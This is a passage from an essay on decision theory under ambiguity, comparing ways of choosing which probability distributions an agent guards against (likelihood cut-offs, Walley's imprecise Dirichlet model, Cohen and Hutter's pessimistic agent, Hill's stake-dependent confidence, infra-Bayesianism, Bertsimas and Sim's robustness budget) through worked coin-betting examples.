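Weirich points out that Gärdenfors and Sahlin never define reliability precisely, though they encourage readers to treat it as the likelihood that a distribution is the correct one. But if the spectator has numbers for those likelihoods, she can use them to average the possible chances. Suppose she gives a likelihood of 0.2 to the chance being 0.25, 0.6 to its being 0.5, and 0.2 to its being 0.75. Her overall credence is then one half and the bet is worth 5, so reliability has no further effect on the bet's value. Savage published this argument in 1954 and credited it to Max Woodbury.

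Halldén, in *Weight of Evidence*, thinks the argument misdescribes how people judge probabilities. They can often give only a minimum probability for a hypothesis and another for its negation, and the two don't add up to one, so there is no complete distribution to average. He also thinks that a comment on a probability usually brings in new evidence. A doctor might say that about one percent of patients die in an operation, then add that the local surgeon has never performed it. The second remark gives the patient a reason to replace the one percent figure, not to average the two remarks.

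Sometimes the comment is a prediction about the inquiry itself. A district attorney has ordered an arrest, but twenty witnesses are still waiting to be interviewed, and one of them may give the suspect an unbreakable alibi. Halldén suggests that the attorney wants to know whether his present opinion will survive the interviews. This is a real difference between strong and weak evidence, and a single credence of 0.9 doesn't express it. But a Bayesian attorney can express it by how far he expects the interviews to move his credence. That expectation gives him a reason to wait for the interviews, but not to assume the least favorable result if he has to decide tonight.

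A fixed level also causes a technical problem if reliability is the likelihood of being correct. Suppose the spectator keeps any distribution with a likelihood of at least 10 percent. If she lists three possible chances for match B and finds them equally likely, all three pass. If she instead lists every whole percentage from 0 to 100, each has a likelihood of about 1 percent and none passes, even though her evidence is the same. She therefore has to compare each distribution's likelihood with that of the most likely one, or set the level for the total likelihood of those she keeps. Later writers have used both methods.

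### Fifty-five heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose an agent has tossed a coin 100 times and seen 55 heads. Percy's terms let it bet on heads, paying 50 cents for a return of $1.10, so the chance of heads must be above 5/11, or about 0.4545, for it to profit on average. At the best estimate of 0.55, its expected profit is 10.5 cents. Whether the agent bets depends on how far below 0.55 it sets its worst case.

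Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, have the agent discard any theory that explains the data too badly compared with the best available theory. For the coin, the agent keeps a chance *p* if

*p*⁵⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁵ ≥ α × 0.55⁵⁵ × 0.45⁴⁵

The left side contains the probability of the observed series of tosses if the chance is *p*, and the right side contains its probability if the chance is 0.55. The cut-off α runs from 0 to 1, and a higher α makes the agent discard more values of *p*. The series is about 0.16 times as probable at *p* = 0.4545 as at 0.55. An agent with a cut-off of 0.2 discards every value below 0.460, including 0.4545, and accepts the bet because it gains at least 0.6 cents on average at the remaining values. An agent with a cut-off of 0.1 keeps values down to 0.443, where the bet loses 1.3 cents on average, and refuses it.

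Epstein and Schneider suggest choosing α by the significance level of a statistical test. A test at the 5 percent level rejects the true value in about one in 20 samples, and in large samples this corresponds to an α of 0.15. The method clearly improves on Gärdenfors and Sahlin's epistemic risk by putting a number on it. But an agent using the 5 percent level refuses the bet, while one using the 10 percent level, where α is about 0.26, accepts it. Both levels are conventions from scientific reporting, unrelated to what the agent stands to win or lose on the coin.

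The cut-off solves belief inertia, in which an agent that starts with every prior learns nothing. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the agent discards a success rate of 0.1 at any ordinary cut-off, because that record would be so unlikely at that rate. But if the cut-off is too severe, the agent concludes too much from too little evidence. After a single toss that lands heads, the best estimate is that the coin always lands heads. With α at 1, the agent keeps only that estimate and would bet on heads at almost any price. With α at 0.5, it keeps every estimate from 0.5 up, so it values the $1.10 bet at 5 cents or more. With α at 0.15, it still guards against a 0.15 chance of heads and refuses the bet.

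Lars Peter Hansen and the economist Thomas Sargent approach the same problem by asking which models the agent could have told apart. A statistician who has to guess from 100 tosses whether a coin's chance of heads is 0.55 or 0.4545 does best to guess 0.55 after 51 or more heads and 0.4545 otherwise. This guess is wrong about 18 percent of the time if the chance is 0.55 and about 16 percent if it is 0.4545. The average, 17 percent, is the detection-error probability. It would be 50 percent for two identical models, and it falls as the models differ more or the sample grows.

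An agent can then guard against every model that it would confuse with its best estimate at least a chosen percentage of the time. It refuses the bet if that level is 10 percent and accepts if it is 20 percent. Applications commonly use levels in this range. Hansen and Sargent mainly use the method to set a penalty like the λ in the rule for agents that doubt their models. They lower λ, which lets the worst-case model move further from the agent's own, until the detection-error probability falls to the chosen level. It seems reasonable for an agent to ignore a possibility that its data would almost certainly have exposed. That principle excludes a chance of 0.2 after 55 heads in 100. It doesn't settle whether to guard against 0.4545, which the data would have exposed most of the time but not nearly always.

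### Walley's imaginary tosses

Walley's remedy for belief inertia was a smaller set of priors, known as the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, every prior in the set adds the same number *s* of imaginary tosses to the real ones, but the priors disagree about how many of the imaginary tosses were heads. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss ranges from

*k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

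The lower end is calculated by counting all the imaginary tosses as tails. Before any real tosses, the range is 0 to 1, so the agent starts in complete ignorance but can learn. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the lower end is 55/(100 + *s*). The agent accepts the bet if *s* is below 21, which puts the lower end above 5/11, and refuses if *s* is above 21.

Walley recommended an *s* of 1 or 2, partly because the range then includes the answers from several standard priors meant to express ignorance. He also wanted the range for an outcome to stay the same when someone divides the other outcomes into finer categories. This avoids the problem that a stranger's coin caused for the rule of comparing next-worst results. With *s* at 2, the lowest chance of heads is 0.539 and the bet is worth at least 9.3 cents. To refuse it, the agent would have to give its initial ignorance as much weight as 21 imaginary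 tails, which is hard to defend after 100 real tosses.

So an agent using Walley's model at its customary setting comfortably accepts, while one using the customary 5 percent test refuses. They differ this much because they treat different things as ambiguous. A prior in Walley's set already averages over the possible biases of the coin, giving little weight to those that fit the record badly. The agent therefore treats its uncertainty about the bias as ordinary risk, and only its choice of prior as ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider's agent, as applied here, keeps each credible bias as a separate distribution and guards against the lowest. After 100 tosses, Walley's range runs from 0.539 to 0.559 with *s* at 2, while the likelihood test with α at 0.15 leaves everything from 0.453 to 0.645. Halving the first range takes about twice as many tosses, and halving the second takes about four times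 as many.

With very little data, the choice between Walley's two recommended values of *s* matters. After one toss that lands heads, the lowest chance of heads is one half if *s* is 1, so the agent accepts the $1.10 bet. If *s* is 2, the lowest chance is one third, so the agent refuses. After two tosses that both land heads, it accepts with either value. People may reasonably find it hasty to accept after two tosses, but a larger *s* would also make the agent slower to learn from every later toss.

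### Guarding against the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a cut-off to choose which models an agent guards against. The agent is an idealized artificial one that learns by trial and reward, and they want it to avoid disasters that its designers haven't thought to describe. It has a credence in every model it considers and updates these credences by Bayes's rule. Before each action, it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined credence exceeds a chosen share β. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

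Suppose the agent's models of the coin are the biases 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, all equally credible before the tosses. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an agent with β at 0.90 keeps no bias below 0.47. At 0.47 the bet gains 1.7 cents on average, so the agent accepts it. An agent with β at 0.95 also keeps 0.45, where the bet loses half a cent on average, so it refuses the bet.

| Number the agent must choose | Accepts the bet at | Refuses it at | Changes its mind at |
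|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood cut-off α | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 0.16 |
| Detection-error level | 20% | 10% | about 17% |
| Walley's *s* | 2 | 30 | 21 |
| Share of credence β | 0.90 | 0.95 | just under 0.95 |

Cohen and Hutter can give a better reason for their number than convention. Their main safety result concerns an event that has never happened, such as some catastrophe. Let *w* be the agent's initial credence in the true model of its environment. Now take a second model that agrees with the true one until the event happens, and from then on predicts zero reward forever. Let *c* × *w* be the initial credence in this second model. The probability that the agent never brings the event about for the first time by its own choice is then at least

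1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the pessimistic model in its set and gives the lowest possible value to any plan that would cause the event right away. It then does something else or hands the decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that designers know to be safe.

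In practice, a designer can't work backwards from an acceptable risk to a value of β, because the calculation requires the agent's credence in the true model, and nobody knows which model is true. If *w* and *c* were each one in a thousand, for example, and the designer accepted a 1 percent chance that the agent causes the event, β would have to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. At 0.95, the formula would guarantee nothing. Cohen and Hutter reply that *w* would be much larger if a mentor first took many actions while the agent watched. That seems right, but watching would not raise *c*, because the two models make the same predictions about everything the agent would see.

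This agent could also average over all of its models, since it has a credence in each. Using a cut-off instead can even make it less cautious than a Bayesian. Suppose it has a credence of 0.96 in a model on which some act gains $1, and a credence of 0.04 in a model on which the same act loses $1,000. With β at 0.95, the first model alone reaches the required share, so the agent ignores the second and acts. A Bayesian with the same credences would expect to lose about $39 and would refuse. Any agent that decides which distributions are credible without considering what they imply can make this mistake. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's spectator could make it if the disastrous distribution fell just short of her level of reliability.

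### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, proposed in 2013 that the level should depend on how much the agent stands to lose or gain. His agent has nested sets of priors. The smallest contains the priors the agent would rely on if little confidence were needed, and larger sets add priors that it finds less credible but hasn't excluded. The agent applies the MMEU rule to a small set when the stakes are low and to a large one when they are high.

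Suppose the agent uses a likelihood cut-off of 0.2 when 50 cents is at stake and 0.1 when $50,000 is at stake. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, it pays 50 cents for the chance of $1.10 but refuses to pay $50,000 for the chance of $110,000. An agent that applies the MMEU rule to a fixed set can't choose this way if every dollar adds the same utility, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number multiplies every expected utility by that number too. Hill's agent is like a traveler who trusts her memory of the timetable for an ordinary outing but checks it before a job interview. The agent also has some protection against the $1,000 loss, because the higher stakes could make it consider the model it would otherwise ignore.

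The agent still has to decide what counts as one choice. If someone offers it the 50-cent bet 100,000 times on the same toss, and it judges each offer separately, it will accept them all and end up with the $50,000 bet it refused. To avoid this, it has to measure the stakes by its total exposure, including bets it has already made.

Hill says the series of sets describes the agent's beliefs, and the rule that matches sets to stakes describes its tastes. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's single level of reliability combines the two. In Hill's account, an agent can cite evidence to defend the order in which it would discard its priors, and can admit that its boldness at given stakes is a matter of character. But the evidence still doesn't determine where the dividing line falls, since a bolder agent with the same beliefs and stakes would use a smaller set.

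*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) adds a rule for learning from new information. The agent keeps the conditional beliefs in which it has more confidence and gives up only those in which it has less. Two familiar methods are special cases of this rule: updating every prior, which can cause belief inertia, and keeping only the priors that made the information most probable, which makes the agent jump to conclusions. Hill's rule avoids the difficulties both methods have when the agent starts from complete ignorance.

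### When more evidence should shrink the set

If the agent had seen 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio at 0.4545 would be less than one in 80 million, and Walley's agent would accept the bet for any *s* below 210. None of the customary settings would lead to a refusal. For a coin that doesn't change, agents with very different cut-offs come to agree as the tosses accumulate.

New evidence shouldn't always make the agent more confident, however. Suppose the first ten tosses all land heads. With α at 0.15, the agent keeps chances of heads from 0.83 to 1. If the next five all land tails, it keeps chances from 0.42 to 0.86, a range more than twice as wide, even though it has 50% more data. This seems to be the right response to a surprise. Epstein and Schneider repeat their test after every observation, so a theory discarded early can return if later results fit it better. An agent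 that discarded theories permanently might have lost the correct one during the first ten tosses.

Epstein and Schneider also show how growing confidence could affect investment. They model an investor who learns about the average return on American stocks from records that begin in 1926. With α at 0.15, the investor puts 5.8 percent of wealth into stocks at the end of 1976 and 59.3 percent at the end of 2004. For a Bayesian with the same attitude to money and no strong initial opinion, the share depends on the estimated return but not on the number of years of data, and it shows no upward trend. To reproduce the other investor's two figures, a Bayesian would have had to begin in 1926 almost certain that stocks would do worse than safe assets. These calculations about imaginary investors aren't evidence that anyone ought to invest this way, but they show that growing confidence can affect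 choices through a cut-off when it would have almost no effect under a reasonable single prior.

Cohen and Hutter's agent gains confidence more selectively. They prove that if the true model is among those the agent considers, the models it keeps eventually predict the results of what it actually does correctly. Its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and it asks for help less often over time. The models may still disagree about actions nobody has tried, so the agent remains cautious about them however long it has lived. This caution makes sense if a mistake could be irreversible, but if an untried action is harmless, the agent may never discover this unless the mentor tries it first.

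Whether ambiguity should disappear depends on what the agent thinks it can learn. In the models of Epstein and Schneider and of Marinacci, an agent that keeps drawing from one unchanging urn eventually loses its ambiguity. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes an agent whose ambiguity can persist even then. The paper was motivated by a 2015 report by Nicholls and colleagues that people's violations of Savage's axiom did not vanish. That finding describes how people choose and leaves open whether they had good reason to keep violating the axiom.

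Epstein and Schneider offer a better reason for lasting caution, an urn whose contents keep changing. It holds five balls, each black or white. A coin toss at the start fixes the color of one ball for good. Before every draw, a new administrator replaces the other four, and the agent knows only that they include at least one of each color. If 60 percent of a very long series of draws are black, the agent concludes that the permanent ball is black. But the next administrator may add one to three more black balls, so the chance of black on the next draw is still between 0.4 and 0.8. Using the worst case, 0.4, the agent values a 50-cent bet on black that returns $1.10 at −6 cents, and it will always refuse that bet. If all five balls had stayed in the urn, the agent would have concluded from the same record that the chance was 0.6 and valued the bet at 16 cents.

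The refusal is sensible if each administrator might do something new. It looks excessive if a million draws have come out 60 percent black with no sign of a change, because the agent is ignoring a regularity that most people would rely on. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they don't explain which features of its surroundings an agent should try to learn about. The agent makes that decision before it sees any data, and in the changing urn the decision matters far more than α, which only affects how quickly the agent becomes sure about the permanent ball.

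## Opponents and unmodelled processes as the dividing line

The administrators who keep refilling Epstein and Schneider's urn don't care whether the agent wins its bets. If they wanted it to lose and could see which color it had bet on, the agent would have a much better reason to assume the worst. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used maximin for games of this kind. An agent might therefore guard against the worst case only where an opponent controls the result, and gamble on everything else.

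### Paranoid Perry

Soares took this idea to its limit with an imaginary agent called Paranoid Perry. Perry is a Bayesian, but it believes that nature wants it to lose and settles whatever is ambiguous after Perry has chosen. With Percy's coin, Perry thinks that nature can give heads any chance from 0.4 to 0.6. If Perry bets on heads, nature will make the chance 0.4, and if Perry bets on tails, nature will make it 0.6. Either bet alone then loses 6 cents on average, so Perry declines each one on its own. It accepts the two together, because the pair gains 10 cents whatever nature does.

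Percy makes the same choices because Perry's expected utility for each act equals the act's MMEU value. Let *C* be the set of distributions that nature can choose from. Perry is certain that nature will respond to any act *a* with the distribution in *C* that is worst for *a*, so its expected utility for *a* is the lowest that any distribution in *C* gives. A Bayesian can therefore follow the MMEU rule exactly, if its credence in heads depends on which bet it takes. Cautious Caul, who cares only about the worst worldpart, makes the same choices without believing in an enemy.

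Perry also answers Ellsberg's urn problem as most people do if it trusts the draw but not whoever filled the urn. If it bets on black, it expects the urn to have no black balls, and if it bets on "red or yellow", it expects no yellow ones. It therefore prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

Perry's belief is harder to accept when the outcome is already settled. Percy's coin has landed, and Anabel's and Zara's abilities are already fixed. When a bookmaker offers 2:1 odds on whichever player Perry chooses, Perry still refuses, because it is certain that whichever player it picks will turn out to be the weaker one. Soares has Perry speculate that nature can alter the past, or that the bookmaker simulated Perry and made the offer only after seeing it pick the wrong player.

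A real opponent who acted yesterday usually can't do either. Suppose the opponent chose the coin yesterday, from coins whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and can't predict what Perry will do. Perry can toss a fair coin to choose heads or tails. It then wins half the time whichever coin the opponent chose, and expects to gain 5 cents. Percy likes this plan too, but he backs out once he sees how his coin landed. Someone facing yesterday's opponent has no reason to back out, since the toss didn't give the opponent another move. An opponent therefore justifies Percy's refusal only if they can see or predict the choice and still affect the result.

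### Bets that somebody offers

In ordinary life, people often face opponents who can respond to them or who know more than they do, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein use this to explain why so many people give Ellsberg's majority answer. Someone who bets on a horse, buys a used car or chooses a political strategy usually has an opponent who can change the odds, so it makes sense to form a habit of avoiding risks that others can manipulate. People then bring the habit into a laboratory where nobody is manipulating anything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit part of this explanation to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who noted in 1991 that people usually offer bets only when they have special information or beliefs. An experimenter can try to offer a bet that conveys nothing about what the experimenter knows or believes, but this is so unusual that subjects may respond as if it were an ordinary bet.

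On this account, Percy's caution makes sense in a game against an opponent but is a mistake otherwise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein draw support from Émile Borel's view that the true probability of an event is the one shared by the best-informed people. If "not knowing the true probability" means that other people are better informed, it calls for caution only when someone better informed may act against the agent.

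They also cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's 2006 advice to investors. He suggested that the typical investor is not cautious enough when the other side probably knows more, and too cautious when both sides are equally ignorant. He advised investors to compare their own knowledge with the other party's when the probabilities are hard for anyone to assess. A set of priors doesn't include this comparison. Percy's range of 0.4 to 0.6 is the same whether the person offering the bet has studied the coin or has never seen it.

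A Bayesian can take account of the comparison by treating the offer as evidence. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent finds these equally likely. A stranger then offers the heads bet. The agent has credence *q* that the stranger knows the bias, in which case he would offer only the bet that it makes unfavourable. If he doesn't know, he picks one of the two bets at random. By Bayes's rule, the agent's credence that the chance of heads is 0.4 rises from one half to (1 + *q*)/2, and the bet is worth

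−6 × (1 + *q*)/2 + 16 × (1 − *q*)/2 = 5 − 11*q* cents

If the agent is sure that the stranger knows nothing, it values the bet at 5 cents, as it would for a fair coin. If it is sure that he knows the bias, it values the bet at −6 cents, as Percy does. It refuses once *q* is above 5/11, or about 45 percent. If the stranger instead lets the agent choose heads or tails, what he knows doesn't matter unless he can foresee the choice, so the Bayesian accepts, while Percy still refuses.

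This seems a better guide to offers from strangers than the MMEU rule, but it doesn't use the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk. It replaces a yes-or-no answer about whether an opponent controls the result with a credence, which can take any value. Some opponents are also less hostile than Perry's. A car dealer wants a high price but may also want the buyer to come back, so he won't necessarily sell the worst car on the lot. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a theorist should use the other players' strategies and incentives to work out how much manipulation to expect, instead of attributing the agent's caution to taste.

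Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account of the experiments is plausible but not proven. They cite a result by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues that, under mild conditions, anyone averse to ambiguity chooses as if playing against an opponent who sets the odds. They accept that choices in Ellsberg's basic experiments therefore can't show, on their own, whether someone dislikes ambiguity or suspects a trick. But they think their explanation predicts more, because it implies that people who are better at judging when a habit applies will be less averse to ambiguity. This fits Halevy's finding that the subjects who could multiply probabilities were mostly indifferent to ambiguity.

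Habits formed in other settings could have the same effect. In a 2005 paper that Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention, Yoram Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp considered bets on several draws from one urn. Suppose each ball is put back after it is drawn, and a bettor wins a prize for each black draw. If the urn is either all black or all white, two draws bring two prizes or none. If it is known to be half black, two draws bring exactly one prize half the time. A Bayesian who dislikes risk prefers the known urn, but would be indifferent if there were only one draw. Someone used to repeated bets might carry this preference over to a single draw.

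### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Treating an offer as evidence works if the Bayesian has considered roughly what the opponent might be doing. Suppose a source produces a long series of bits, and the agent believes that they come from a coin whose chance of landing 1 is either 0.4 or 0.6. Each round it may bet on 0 or 1, but not both, on Percy's terms. Its credence in the more probable bit is always at least one half, so it expects to gain at least 5 cents each round and always bets. If the source can predict the agent's bet and always produces the other bit, the agent loses 50 cents a round. After 1,000 rounds it is $500 poorer, and it still expects to gain from the next bet, because it considers only hypotheses in which the bits come from a coin.

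Adding the hypothesis that the source is predicting the agent would solve the problem here, but it may not work against an opponent who is also learning. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other is using some strategy from a class *H*. A strategy that does well against everything in *H* may not belong to *H*. If Alice's strategy is in *H*, Bob's may have to come from outside it, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

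The same thing can happen without an opponent. An agent's hypotheses have to be simple enough for it to compute, and the world is more complicated than that because it contains the agent and much else. Learning theorists call a problem "realizable" if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Many of their guarantees assume realizability, which is rare outside games and simulations.

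### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents in this position. The agent gives up trying to describe the whole environment and looks for properties that it can describe. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. This property doesn't constrain the remaining bits, so it corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is certain to be 0, rather than to a single distribution.

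A hypothesis in this theory is therefore a closed, convex set of distributions, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors. The agent judges each way of acting by its lowest expected utility over the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst member of the set "Murphy", but the agent doesn't have to believe, as Perry does, that Murphy exists. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as this lowest value on average, and it will do better if nothing is working against it.

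Suppose the even bits in a sequence come from a fair coin, and the odd bits come from a source the agent can't model. The agent's hypothesis contains every distribution in which each even bit is 1 with probability one half, whatever came before it. Like Percy, the agent can bet 50 cents for a return of $1.10.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Guaranteed average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 is 1 | 1/2 | 5 cents |
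| Bit 1 is 1 | 0 | −50 cents |
| Bit 2 matches bit 1 | 1/2 | 5 cents |
| Bit 3 matches bit 2 | 0 | −50 cents |

The agent bets on the even bits but refuses to bet on the odd ones at any odds. The last two rows show that labelling each bit as risky or ambiguous isn't enough. Both bets involve one bit of each kind, but the coin that produces bit 2 is fair whatever bit 1 was, while the source of bit 3 may have responded to bit 2 by producing the opposite. The hypothesis therefore has to specify what each process can respond to as well as how often it produces a 1.

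Updating on news creates the problem that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found with Ellsberg's urn. Diffractor and Vanessa give another example, in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin landed tails, but if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and does not assign probabilities to them.

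The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5 on average. Naming the side that landed up guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

Diffractor and Vanessa have the agent remember what it would have expected from the tails result: 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, after multiplying by the chance of tails. Adding these amounts back makes "tails" the better answer again. The agent becomes dynamically consistent and has no need to pay to avoid news. But it now counts results that can no longer occur, which violates what Siniscalchi calls consequentialism. Anyone who thought it absurd for a bet on black to depend on a lost prize for yellow will object to this too.

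### What the agent can learn

If the agent had only one hypothesis, it would never bet on the odd bits, even if a million of them in a row had been 1. An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses and tries to do well under whichever are true. Suppose it also has the hypothesis that each odd bit has at least a 0.6 chance of being 1, whatever came before. Under this hypothesis, betting on 1 gains at least 16 cents a round on average.

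The agent can try the bet and stop if it ever falls $10 behind. If the source is hostile, the agent loses about $10 in total, however long the sequence runs. If the second hypothesis is true, the chance that bad luck ever makes it stop is less than one in 40,000. The agent can make its average shortfall per round as small as it likes in either case by letting the $10 limit rise slowly with the number of rounds it plans to play.

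*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) turns this into a general theory. In each model *M*, every act *a* has a convex set *M(a)* of distributions over what the agent might observe. The guaranteed value of *a* is its lowest expected reward over *M(a)*.

Let *V* be the highest value that any act guarantees. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is *T* × *V* minus its expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows. That environment may change from round to round and respond to what the agent has done. This regret compares the agent with someone who knew the true model but had to guard against everything the model leaves open, whereas Savage's compared it with someone who knew the state.

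Appel and Kosoy call a class of models learnable if the agent can keep its regret below some constant times *T* to a power less than 1, whichever model is true, so that its average shortfall shrinks toward zero. They show that whether a class is learnable depends largely on how much the agent could lose against models it can't yet distinguish using its observations. More than one model can be true at once, and the agent does roughly as well as the most favorable true one guarantees. For example, if the odd bits really are 1 at least 60 percent of the time, the agent isn't held back by the weaker hypothesis that they could be anything.

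In one standard problem, where the agent chooses a series of moves in each episode, earlier work had kept regret over *T* episodes to about *T* to the power 2/3. Appel and Kosoy reduce this to about the square root of *T*. For a million episodes, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. But they don't provide a fast way to compute what the agent should do.

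Kosoy and Pathak do so for a special case, in which the set of acts and the set of outcomes are each a ball, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome through linear equations. Their agent begins with a guess about these averages that is too narrow, and repeats whichever act has the best guaranteed value under that guess. If the results fall outside the guess, it widens the guess and chooses again. The agent is pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*, and no method can do much better.

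Small changes make the problem far harder. If the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, finding the best act is NP-hard even when the agent already knows the true hypothesis, so computer scientists believe that no method can do it quickly in every case. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which learning to act well is hard, even though an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best act. An agent that leaves part of the world out of its model to save computation may therefore find that the worst-case calculation also takes too much computation.

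All these guarantees depend on at least one of the agent's hypotheses being true. If the "fair" coin behind the even bits sometimes has a 0.49 chance of landing 1, the agent's hypothesis is false and it has no guarantee. The agent can widen its hypothesis to allow any chance from 0.49 to 0.51 and still expect at least 3.9 cents from each bet. But it then has to decide how wide the range should be, as does an agent that goes by strength of evidence.

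### If the unmodelled part could ruin everything

A hypothesis that leaves enough unspecified might seem to make every act worthless. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis allows for a meteor strike whatever the agent does. Every act then has the same worst case, and the agent faces the same ties between acts as a full maximin agent.

Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid many of these ties by assigning credences to whole hypotheses. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.95 in an ordinary hypothesis and 0.05 in one under which anything could happen. Its value for an act is

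0.95 × (guaranteed value under the ordinary hypothesis) + 0.05 × (worst possible utility)

The second term is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks them, and the agent behaves as if the ordinary hypothesis were certain. If phoning its family would make the meteor slightly less terrible, the agent would phone them, provided the call had almost no downside. But an agent that treated the meteor as ambiguous within its only hypothesis might spend every day saying goodbye to its family.

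This reply fails if doing nothing avoids the disaster. Suppose an act gains $1 under the ordinary hypothesis but could lose up to $1,000 under the other. Doing nothing is worth zero under both. At the same credences, and assuming the largest loss, the act is worth 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$49.05, so the agent does nothing. It would act only if its credence in the second hypothesis were below 1 in 1,001. The agent therefore has to use an ordinary credence to decide how seriously to take the unmodelled danger.

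Learning may not help either. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent can try a risky act and see what happens, because it gets another round after a bad result and the reward in each round has a lower limit. If one mistake could end the sequence of rounds, testing whether an act is safe might be that mistake. No agent can then learn to act well both if the act is fatal and if it is the only good one. The guarantees don't cover such cases, where an agent might most want protection.

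### A budget for bad luck

Planners can also keep worst-case methods from forbidding everything by assuming that only a limited number of uncertain quantities will take their worst values at once. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, suggested this limit and called it Γ. The planner guards against whichever Γ quantities would do the most damage together and assumes that the rest take their usual values, as if Perry's enemy could interfere with only a few things.

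Suppose a driver has 100 deliveries to make. Each usually takes 10 minutes but could take anywhere from 4 to 16.

| Deliveries allowed to go as badly as possible (Γ) | Time to set aside | Chance of running over, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 minutes | no useful limit |
| 20 | 1,120 minutes | 13.5% |
| 30 | 1,180 minutes | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1,600 minutes | 0% |

The limits in the last column come from a formula that Bertsimas and Sim proved, exp(−Γ²/2*n*), where *n* is the number of uncertain quantities. The driver can protect the schedule almost completely by setting aside 18 percent more time than usual, while full protection requires 60 percent more. The planner doesn't need to know how likely each delay is, but the formula requires delivery times to be independent and as likely to fall below the usual time as above it by the same amount. A snowstorm could slow all 100 deliveries at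 once, and the 1.1 percent limit would then no longer apply.

The planner can choose Γ by deciding how large a chance of failure is acceptable, which is better than choosing it by habit. The choice still requires judgment, because another planner might accept a different chance, and both have to treat the independence of the delays as known. The budget also doesn't help if one quantity can ruin the plan by itself. If a single bridge might collapse and stop the driver for good, even a Γ of 1 rules out every route that crosses it. The planner must then either leave the bridge off the list of uncertain quantities or never cross it.

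### Who decides what to leave out

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cleans and cooks in a family's house. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People are harder to predict, and they may act differently because of what the robot did earlier, so the robot's hypotheses allow a set of distributions for their behavior. This division is sensible, but others are possible. Someone who had watched the family for a year could give good odds on when they eat breakfast, and the robot can't predict exactly how an old carpet will behave.

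A more principled answer is to draw the line at the limits of the agent's computation. The agent would treat an uncertainty as ordinary risk if its hypotheses can specify it, and as ambiguity if specifying it would take more computation than the agent has. That would explain why two agents with the same evidence draw the line differently. For example, an agent with a faster computer might discover that the odd bits follow a complicated formula and start betting on them.

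An agent nearly always has enough computing power to use some precise hypothesis. Assuming that the odd bits also come from a fair coin takes no more computation than assuming they could be anything. But the agent can't be sure that the precise hypothesis is true. A Bayesian may reply that nobody needs to be sure in order to bet, and the infra-Bayesian guarantee is little reason to disagree when there is one bet on one odd bit and no sign of an opponent. The guarantee matters much more over thousands of rounds against a source that may be predicting the agent, because a Bayesian who considered only coin-flip hypotheses could lose every round.

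The agent also has to decide how to use its limited computing power. The robot could use it to build a better model of the family or of the carpet, and whichever it neglects will remain ambiguous. It can choose the model that would improve its work more, but to judge that, it needs some idea of how the family and the carpet are likely to behave.

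## Alternatives that really exist as the dividing line

Cautious Caul is cautious because it believes that every worldpart exists and contains a version of Caul, so its caution can be explained without an enemy or a shortage of computing power. If so, the line between ambiguity and ordinary risk depends on a fact about the universe. Caul guards against the worst case among alternatives that all exist, and gambles when only one exists and it doesn't know which.

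### Sharing among people who exist

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, imagines someone whose choice will affect a group of children. Suppose there are two, and the chooser can give each 40 units of utility, or give one 100 and the other nothing. If both children will be alive, the chooser knows exactly what each plan will do. Someone who picks the equal plan doesn't want one child to do well at the other's expense. They aren't being pessimistic, because nothing is uncertain.

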